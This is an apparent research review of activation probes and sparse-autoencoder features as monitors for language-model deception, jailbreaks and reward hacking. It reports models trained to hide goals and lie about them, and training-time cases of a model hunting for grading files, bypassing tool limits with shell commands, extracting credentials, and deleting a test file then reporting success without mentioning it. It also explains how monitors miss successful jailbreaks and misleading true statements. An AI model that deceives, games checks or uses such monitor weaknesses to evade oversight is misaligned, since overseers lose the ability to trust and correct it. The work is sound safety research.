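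Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, because anyone can check those labels. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. The tests included eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last.

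These results are impressive for probes trained mostly on a different kind of lie. But much of the signal was available without a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No". This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%.

For one of the eight models, it is unclear whether some denials should be labelled as lies. The model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false positive rate. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users, in which case those denials aren't lies. They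 could also be lies that the probe missed. Either way, the probe would probably not have alerted an operator who questioned the model as a free user.

Labels obtained by asking the model are unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the standard Llama-3.3-70B 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar matters. Nobody had trained the model to have such a goal, but it falsely confessed on four questions. A probe trained with those answers as labels would learn some of the model's mistakes about itself.

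Even a perfect lie detector would miss dangerous models that believe what they say. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that lies about a harmful belief (the "liar") with one that sincerely holds it (the "fanatic"). One probe, which read activations just before the final answer, detected the liar 100% of the time and the fanatic 0%. In the middle layers, a second probe, for deceptive intent, flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21%, and an honest model 33%, so its flags there could not be used to pick out the fanatic.

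## Can individual features serve as monitors?

Unlike probes, SAEs don't need labels, which are hard to get right for deception. A developer could therefore set an alarm on a concealment feature without first collecting examples of the model concealing something.

Features are also easier to interpret than probes. When a probe's score rises, an operator can't tell why from the score alone, but they can look up other texts that activate a feature and see what those texts have in common. A Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), did this while building a detector for harmful requests. They found that one of the features that best separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have done well just by checking for question marks. The team isn't sure it would have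 noticed this problem with linear probes alone.

The most ambitious hope is that features will reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the team's results, attributes only about 35% of the field's expected value to this. He expects more from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, when a model and its user agree, the model gives the same answer whether it is stating its own belief or the user's. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up much, since developers could work on creating better data instead.

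### Rough descriptions and missing concepts

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it. To check each description, a language model used it to predict where the feature would be active in other texts. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was only 0.33, even with the best of the three models that wrote descriptions, so many descriptions are a rough guide at best.

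The number of safety-related features depended heavily on the SAE's settings. At one place in the model, an SAE that used 200 features at a time produced 1,160 safety-related features. Another that used 2,000 at a time reconstructed the activations much more accurately but produced none. A developer who picked the SAE with the best reconstruction would have had no safety-related features to monitor.

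Relevant features can also be only weakly active on content that a monitor should detect. Three features tracked whether the model recognised a web address as a pornographic site, but they were barely active for OnlyFans, which the model confidently classified as an adult site. In another test, the model refused an English request about selling a child for sex but complied with a Hindi version. Between the English and Hindi versions, the activity of one feature for exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 to zero, and another fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Weng and colleagues think the model failed to grasp the concept in Hindi. If they are right, a monitor based on these features would have given its weakest signal when the model's own safeguards failed. This is only one pair of prompts, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

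When an SAE splits a concept across several features, an alarm on one feature covers only part of the concept. An operator can monitor all of the features, but if ten features each raise false alarms on a different 1% of harmless cases, the combined false positive rate is 10%. It may also be unclear which features belong together. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes in Llama 3.1.

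### Features against probes

Smith and colleagues had expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few features has fewer ways than a linear probe to pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training examples. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests that were often disguised with jailbreaks. The test prompts came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous request into capital letters without answering it.

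The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did worse, although training the SAE further on chat conversations helped. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, but these small sets transferred less well to unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe, contrary to the team's prediction. Some of the loss came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, since probes trained on reconstructed activations generally did slightly worse than probes trained on the originals. The comparison was a little unfair to the SAE because the team had used its features to find and remove misleading cues such as the question marks, and the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

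Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested many more datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, probes on a few features rarely performed best in that study, and did so only when the training labels were badly corrupted or possibly when examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that researchers can find misleading cues without an SAE by reading the texts that score highest on a linear probe.

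Marks argues that these experiments don't really test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe with good labels. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels. A feature for the model's concept would then be worse at detecting what people call harmful, but it might be better at predicting what the model does, such as whether it refuses. Predicting the model's actions would be a fairer test of a feature meant to monitor behaviour, but passing that test wouldn't show that features are good at detecting harmful requests.

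Features did better in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), in which two OpenAI researchers compared ways of using GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. They recorded each SAE feature's highest activity in a text, picked the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. This classifier generally beat a plain probe on the last token.

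Much of this advantage probably came from reading the whole text, since features read only at the last token did substantially worse, except on sentiment. The study did not compare the classifier with attention probes, which also combine information from many tokens. Smith and colleagues report that taking each feature's highest activity did not consistently beat attention probes in Kantamneni's study. The feature classifier generalised worse than plain probes in two of Tillman and Mossing's four tests on unfamiliar data.

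A third method needed the fewest examples. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a probe on the activation at the end of the question. They recommend this method when an operator can run the extra computation. When the operator can't but has plenty of training data, they suggest SAE features.

A classifier that uses 1,000 features also loses most of the appeal of features, because it needs labelled examples and nobody can sum up its alarms in a short description. A classifier with ten features was competitive at detecting harassment when there was enough training data. It is much easier to interpret but still needs labels.

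### Features that follow words

A single feature with a clear description would avoid these problems if the description were right. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. Following common practice, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text, 45 to 90% of the features became more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

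Those figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23 to 66% of features showed a large effect, so the "reasoning" label is still doubtful for many of them.

For features that didn't respond to inserted words, the researchers had another language model guess what pattern each one detected. The model then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and reworded genuine reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is very strict, because a language model that keeps searching for counterexamples could probably fool most detectors, including useful ones. The result shows that the features are easy to fool, but it doesn't measure their error rate on ordinary text.

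Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour words. They write an activation during reasoning as:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector spread over many other directions, representing the many ways to express the same reasoning. Even when the dictionary contains every direction needed, a penalty of λ on total activity shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero.

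Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls only from 1 to 0.8. If g is spread over 100 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1 and most of them disappear. By the theorem, less than 6% of this part's squared length remains on average. The SAE therefore keeps the word and discards most of the reasoning. This simplified model leaves out how real SAEs train, but it shows how the problem can arise even with a perfect dictionary.

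A feature labelled "deception" could similarly be tracking words such as "secretly". Ma and colleagues didn't test safety features, so we don't know how common this problem is among them. The usual feature descriptions can't rule it out because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, they are based on the texts that activate a feature and not on how it affects the model's behaviour.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

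Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, describes a large-scale use of features during reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for good results on tasks, so it can also reward cheating that the grader misses.

To find features to monitor, an automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a reward without properly doing the task). Researchers added features that had stood out in individual transcripts. They regularly sampled new transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activity in each one, and flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. It then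 picked out worrying groups, and people reviewed the most serious.

The filtering is essential because the false alarms from many features add up.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found them. In another, the model couldn't complete a task with the browser tools it had, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active. In a third, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions it regarded as moral.

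These examples show that features can lead people to real problems, but not how reliably. Anthropic gives no false positive rate or count of missed problems, and it doesn't compare the features with a language model that reads the same transcripts. The search for scoring files and the shell commands were visible in the text, so a text monitor might have found them too.

Features may be more useful for monitoring when the text looks innocent. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left a place for the user to add the setting later and explained this in a comment. The comment didn't mention hiding or evading anything, but features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active.

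In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer they contained. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active when the model widened its stated margin of error so that its answer wouldn't look too exact. Anthropic takes the absence of worrying features during the search as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. That is plausible, but it depends on the SAE having a feature that would have become active if the model had planned to look.

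The SAE lacked some features. In one training run, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of tokens, its descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one. The verbaliser's descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected the model's actions. Even so, a monitor for awareness of graders would have had no SAE feature to use. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, so a monitor using that feature could still have flagged the transcript.

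### A feature that can cause or prevent an action

Anthropic also steered features to see whether they affected behaviour. In one test, the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. Steering against an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model ignore this option and use ordinary methods. Steering towards the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but this was because the model often recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

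In some other settings, moderate steering towards a feature made bad behaviour more common, while stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic calls this the dual role of "transgressive action" features. Its explanation is that such a feature represents both an action and the fact that the action is bad, so weak activation makes the model consider the action and strong activation triggers a refusal. There is weak supporting evidence from the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature. All ten were negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but even the top three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature.

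A simple example shows how both effects can come from one feature. Let x be the feature's activity, and suppose the push towards a forbidden action is:

push = x − 3 × max(0, x − 2)

The model acts whenever the push is above 1, so it acts at x = 2, where the push is 2. Removing the feature lowers the push to 0, and raising x to 4 lowers it to −2, so either change prevents the action. Ablation would suggest that the feature causes the action, while strong steering would suggest that the feature prevents it.

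An alarm that sounds whenever x is above 1.5 would catch the forbidden action at x = 2, but it would also sound for the refusal at x = 4. Raising the threshold to 3 to reduce false alarms would make things worse, because the alarm would then sound only for refusals. It isn't clear whether a feature like this ever reaches such high activity without steering, especially since Anthropic adds the direction at every token. Operators could check by comparing the feature's unsteered activity in refusals and in violations.

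An alarm on a feature with a mixed role is therefore best treated as evidence that the model is processing a forbidden option, not that it is about to take that option or considers it wrong. In the permissions case, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate, even though the policy-violation features were active. To interpret the alarm, an operator also has to look at what the model did next.

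Other signals had a more consistent role. Anthropic cut real coding transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them under steering. Adding directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for negative emotions or careful thinking had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion directions were also more active on average before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think. The same directions therefore both predicted and influenced destructive actions, though few people would have thought to label positive emotion as a warning sign. However, these directions came from contrasting texts, not from an SAE, and an average difference doesn't show how well they would flag individual cases.

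The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. A steering test at one stage may therefore not predict the same feature's effects at a later stage.

### Choosing features by their effects

Developers can also use causal evidence earlier, when deciding which features to examine. OpenAI researchers had previously picked the features whose activity differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one, then steered each of them. Those features may not cause the misbehaviour, so in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead selected features by a version of the attribution score that Sarkar and Deka used.

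Let L measure how unlikely the model considers a particular reply. For a feature with direction d, they estimate how much L would rise if the activation's component along d were replaced by its average value:

attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the rate at which L changes with the activation. The result is large and positive when the feature is unusually active and that activity makes the reply more likely. The researchers calculate it for a bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt, subtract one result from the other, and average the differences over many pairs. The estimate can be poor when the model's response to a change is far from linear.

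The first test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The 100 features chosen by attribution included more that could steer the model's behaviour towards or away from misalignment than the 100 chosen by activity did. The same was true of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

One feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to normal models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, according to an automatic grader. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and extreme language. But the texts that activated it most were long political arguments, so a monitor based on this feature would probably flag a lot of harmless political writing.

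Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why the two ways of choosing features disagree. An intervention can move the activation in a direction that never varies across ordinary prompts, so observing those prompts can't reveal its effect. The model's gradients supply the missing information. In tests on four combinations of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases where deletion had an effect. Linear probes were right in only 17 to 35% of those cases. Some of the probes' errors may come from features that were inactive at the one position the probes read, since a probe predicts no change for those.

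This is a strong argument for using attribution to change a model's behaviour. For an alarm, the features that best predict the behaviour are still the obvious choice, whether or not they cause it. Attribution also needs examples of good and bad replies, so it helps more with investigating a known problem than with finding an unnoticed one.

### Leads for people and alarms that act

Whether a feature is good enough for monitoring depends on how its activation is used. In discovery, a person checks each lead before anyone acts on it, as Anthropic did with its training transcripts, so a false alarm wastes some reading time. In automatic detection, the alarm itself blocks a reply or stops a run, so every mistake has a direct effect.

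Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious problem, and a feature catches 30 of them with a 1% false positive rate. It flags about 1,029 transcripts, of which only about 3% have the problem. This is very useful for discovery, because a reviewer who read the same number at random would expect to find about one problem. As an automatic alarm, the same feature would miss 70 problems and stop 999 harmless runs.

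Smith and colleagues reached a similar view of where SAEs are useful. They gave SAE research a lower priority after their disappointing results, but still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained failures and finding faults in datasets. Marks notes that simpler methods can do well here too. In a model investigation exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE. Features used for discovery therefore need to be compared with simpler search methods, just as features used for detection need to be compared with probes.

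Human review doesn't remove the problem of misleading descriptions, either. A reviewer who sees that a "guilt and shame" feature was active may judge the emptied files more harshly than one who sees only that the deletion tool was missing. Reviewers can limit this bias by judging the transcript before they see the feature's name. Their verdicts can then be used as labels to train a probe, though they will include few examples of problems that didn't activate the chosen features.

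## When do monitors built on correlation fail?

The main objection to monitors built on correlation is that a signal that doesn't drive a behaviour is a reliable sign of it only while something else keeps the two correlated. A probe's score doesn't show when that correlation has broken. Similarly, a barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin still gives a reading, but the reading no longer depends on the weather.

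In the two-coordinate model, z sets both a and b, but only b determines whether the model lies. The sign of a agrees with the output 95.6% of the time. Suppose a new kind of prompt makes the sign of a random, independent of z. Agreement falls to 50%, and a monitor that reads a does no better than chance. A monitor that reads b is still right every time, because the output depends only on b.

The tie may also break in only some runs. If it breaks in a share p of them:

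agreement = 0.956(1 − p) + 0.5p

If a tenth of runs are affected (p = 0.1), overall agreement falls only to about 91%. An operator who watched only the average might not worry, although the monitor would be useless in those runs.

### Do causal variables predict better?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this objection by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly. They built each predictor on one version of a task and tested it on versions with changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Such changes create a distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on.

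The model's five tasks were to name the person a sentence mentions only once, judge whether a price falls within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to hide its knowledge of Harry Potter. The shifts included a different currency symbol, typos, Chinese names and reworded instructions. Every shift lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%.

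For each task, the researchers started from an existing account of how models solve it. In the name task, the model works out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. The researchers used DAS, which learns a subspace by patching, to find where the model stores this position.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether that subspace still does its job. The researchers record its content for a test sentence and patch it into k other sentences that the model has already handled correctly. If the test sentence's answer came second, each patched run should now produce the second name in its own sentence. The score is the share of runs that do:

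score = (patched runs with the expected answer) / k

A high score suggests that the model worked out the position correctly, so its own answer is probably right. Value probing needs less compute because it avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier to tell "first" from "second" within the subspace and treats a confident classification as a sign of a correct answer.

The baselines were the model's confidence in its answer and ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on activations from the causal site, where DAS had found the variable. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for each task, averaged over the task's two shifts.

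| Task | Probe at the causal site | Probe at the last prompt token | Probe at a site outside the known mechanism | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Prices | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Cities | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Exam questions | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Harry Potter | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The price and city tasks are the best evidence for the objection. On ordinary prompts, the probe at the causal site and the probe at the last token had the same AUROC, 0.955 for prices and 0.895 for cities. Under shift, the performance of the probe at the causal site fell less. An operator therefore couldn't have used ordinary test data to choose between them.

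Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor under eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With Chinese names, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with at most 0.767 for the model's confidence.

The advantage didn't hold in every test. When the researchers reworded the name task, a probe outside the known mechanism scored 0.749, while the one at the causal site scored 0.665. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal site was the last token, so choosing it made no difference. The Harry Potter task is the closest to a safety setting, because the model has to withhold information. With longer passages, the model's confidence predicted success better than counterfactual simulation did (0.931 against 0.860), but with reworded instructions, confidence was slightly worse (0.739 against 0.772).

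The choice of shifts also favoured causal variables. Huang and colleagues deliberately changed only what the task's mechanism should ignore, so the changes were most likely to disturb non-causal signals. A shift that made the model solve the task in a new way would be a harder test. Their method also needs an account of the mechanism in advance, which nobody has for strategic deception.

A variable can be essential to a model's answer and still reveal little about whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, but some of their early-layer representations had strong causal effects and still predicted poorly. These representations encode easy steps, which the model probably computes correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

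### Probes that learn a cue

Sometimes the tie between a signal and its target exists only in the training data. Let y be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose one coordinate, s, carries real information about harm, while another, c, follows a superficial cue, like the question marks that Smith and colleagues found in only one of their datasets:

s = y + noise with a standard deviation of 1

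c = y + noise with a standard deviation of 0.5

The cue is less noisy, so the best linear probe, s + 4c, gives it four times as much weight. The probe's AUROC in training is 0.999. If the cue later appears at random in both kinds of prompt, the AUROC falls to about 0.63, although s alone would still give 0.92. If the cue instead marks the harmless prompts, the AUROC falls to 0.03. This is one way a probe can do worse than guessing, as some of the deception probes did on unfamiliar datasets.

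Steering might not expose the problem, because the probe's direction also changes s, which the model may use.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, where they tested a harmfulness score on prompts in simple text encodings. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score separated them from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple statistic of how evenly a text uses its characters, which involves no language model, reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both sets of prompts, the harmfulness score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance, so the first result reflected the encoding rather than the harm.

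Classifiers that read the same activations can differ in how much their performance drops when the prompts change. Luo and colleagues' main classifier combined many decision trees. On familiar data, it and two linear classifiers all had AUROCs near 0.98. On translated, reworded and otherwise shifted prompts, the tree-based classifier averaged 0.75 and the linear ones 0.55 and 0.64. Part of this gap came from a set of Japanese prompts that translation had made unusually alike, so the averages may exaggerate the difference.

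Causal selection would help with a cue c that the model does not use. Intervening on c alone would have no effect, so a developer could drop it from the probe. But causal selection would keep superficial cues that affect the model's output, and features that respond to words such as "wait" may well influence what the model writes next. In the encoding experiment, the model may not have decoded the prompts well enough to represent their harm at all, in which case there was no better signal to select.

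### Successful attacks with low harm scores

A monitor can also fail when it accurately measures the wrong target. An operator who wants to stop jailbreaks cares most about the attacks that would succeed. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score for harmful prompts also identifies those attacks.

The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak prompt. To score each prompt, they inserted a few learned vectors at a fixed position before the user's text, measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention from the end of the prompt to these vectors, and trained a classifier on the measurements. They removed the vectors before generating the model's replies, then used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each reply as harmful or not.

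The jailbreak prompts raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful replies from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to a still respectable 0.803. But among the 100 harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, the score's AUROC for picking out the 27 successes was only 0.220, with a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343. The attacks that worked usually had lower harm scores than the ones that failed.

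With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, a filter based on the score blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It stopped more successful attacks than blocking 5% of prompts at random would have, but it mostly blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway.

The reversal also appeared in four internal signals other than the inserted vectors, including one that inserted nothing into the prompt. Their AUROCs for success were 0.145 to 0.248. Across seven stronger types of attack and several models, the pooled AUROC was 0.313. The reversal mostly disappeared with Mistral, which complied with most of the plain harmful requests. The comparisons share the same 200 requests, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Automatic judges also disagreed about which replies were harmful, though a second judge's labels gave the same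 0.220 in the main test.

A simple mechanism could produce this result. Suppose the model has an internal harm signal x and refuses whenever x is above 1. Causal selection would choose x because it completely controls refusal. But every successful attack has an x of 1 or less, and every failed attack has a higher one, so among harmful prompts x has an AUROC of zero for predicting success, which is a fully reversed ranking. Luo and colleagues suggest instead that jailbreak prompts weaken the harm signal and separately change the process that governs compliance. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

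Flagging low harm scores instead of high ones wouldn't help, because harmless prompts also score low. Combining the score with a text monitor might work better. A request that the text monitor rates as harmful, but that barely activates the model's own harm signal, could be the most dangerous kind. The English and Hindi prompt pair that Weng and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since the exploitation features were weaker in the version that the model answered.

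The activations contained the information needed to predict whether an attack would succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same measurements, but with successful and failed attacks as its labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930. On types of jailbreak prompt missing from its training data, it still reached 0.875. On a separate collection of more natural attacks, its AUROC was 0.725, not far above the 0.651 of a classifier that only counted words. Changing the labels therefore fixed much of the problem without any causal evidence, though these labels apply to one model and have to be collected again for another.

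### Deception without a false statement

Lie detectors have a similar mismatch, because people can deceive without lying. In the case *Bronston v. United States*, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it hid that he had also had accounts of his own.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether language models can deceive without lying. He gave three models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For example, a model asked what industry Broadcom works in could say that the company originally manufactured LEDs. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it only 22 times, fewer than random choice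 would produce.

Berger then trained two sets of probes to separate true statements from false ones, one on single statements and the other on each statement as a reply to a question. Berger ran both sets on all the answers, and the table shows how often each probe classified an answer as false.

| Model and format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
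| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, single statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

With single statements, the probes caught far fewer misleading answers than lies. Dialogue narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reduced false alarms. Mistral's results are hard to interpret because its probes correctly classified only 61 to 66% of ordinary true and false statements.

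The improvement is a little puzzling, because the misleading answers are true. A probe that detected only truth would flag them about as rarely as honest ones. In a dialogue, a false statement is also an unexpected reply to the question, so the probes may have learned to detect unexpected replies. If so, they would also flag harmless changes of subject, but Berger didn't test this.

The probes also processed answers a person had written, which the model might not have chosen. The activations may therefore not contain any intention to deceive, and a probe might do better or worse when a model misleads someone on its own initiative.

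Choosing a truth signal by its causal effects wouldn't solve this problem. A direction that fully controlled which statements a model treats as true would still correctly represent Bronston's reply as true. Berger recommends adding examples of deception without lies to the training data and looking for representations of what the model expects its listener to believe, which is closer to what deception means.

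### When the model changes

Companies regularly update their models, and a probe trained on the old version may not work on the new one. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four targets on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the original probes.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. Only 1.9% lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more damage. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, 43% of probes lost at least 0.05 and 14% fell below 0.70. When the model was already quantised before fine-tuning, 54% lost at least 0.05.

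The results also depended on what the probes were meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a test of telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan's fine-tuning included training on how to handle personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had usually survived and the original probes had failed mainly because the activations had shifted. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair, but the standard was lenient, since a repair counted as successful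 if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70.

A probe's threshold can fail even when its AUROC hardly changes. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a threshold T:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

If a monitor's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If an update adds 1 to every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the AUROC doesn't change, but the false positive rate at that threshold rises to about 9%. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the false positive rate falls to about 0.04%, and the monitor misses many more harmful prompts.

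Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect probes in 18 comparisons between public versions of models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged across versions. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

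The false positive rate rose most, from 1% to 15%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the original. An update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral to the next instead cut the detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed in either case, falling from 0.917 to 0.911 in the first and from 0.978 to 0.973 in the second, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed both problems.

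Duan found large AUROC losses, while Shire and Kim found almost none. The two studies used different updates and targets, so they don't contradict each other. Duan's probes also read the last token at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens at the layer that had worked best before the update. Averaging and a good choice of layer may have made Shire and Kim's probes more stable.

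The threshold problem is fairly easy to detect and repair. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. Across many layers of the first seven updated models, this check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 2%. Choosing a new threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But in the worst Mistral case, the probe still caught fewer harmful prompts after the repair (35.1%) than before the update (39.6%).

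Even if realigning the activations preserves a probe's AUROC, an operator may still need to choose a new threshold. When Shire and Kim mapped new activations back to old ones, much as Duan had, the probes kept their AUROC. But with one type of map, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three sets of updates. With a second type, it was off by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases.

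Changes in the prompts can cause the same problem even when the model stays fixed. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, moving to a dataset of natural jailbreaks lowered the AUROC from 0.985 to 0.850. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Adjusting the threshold raised F1 to 0.664.

The choice of harmless prompts matters, as it did in Al Zami and colleagues' test. When Luo and colleagues set the threshold using familiar harmless prompts, the monitor caught 3% of harmful prompts in the new dataset. It would have caught 25% with a threshold set using the new dataset's own harmless prompts.

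### Causal signals can move too

A monitor that reads a causal signal can also fail after an update. Suppose an update adds 1 to b in the two-coordinate model and the later layers adjust, so that the model now lies whenever b is above 1. The model behaves as before, and b still causes every lie. But a monitor that kept its old threshold of zero would flag half of all honest runs, even though its AUROC would still be 1.

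The update could also make the later layers read coordinate a instead of b. Then b would no longer cause the output but only correlate with it, and a monitor that reads b would agree with the output 95.6% of the time. A monitor that reads a, which used to be the worse of the two, would now match the output exactly.

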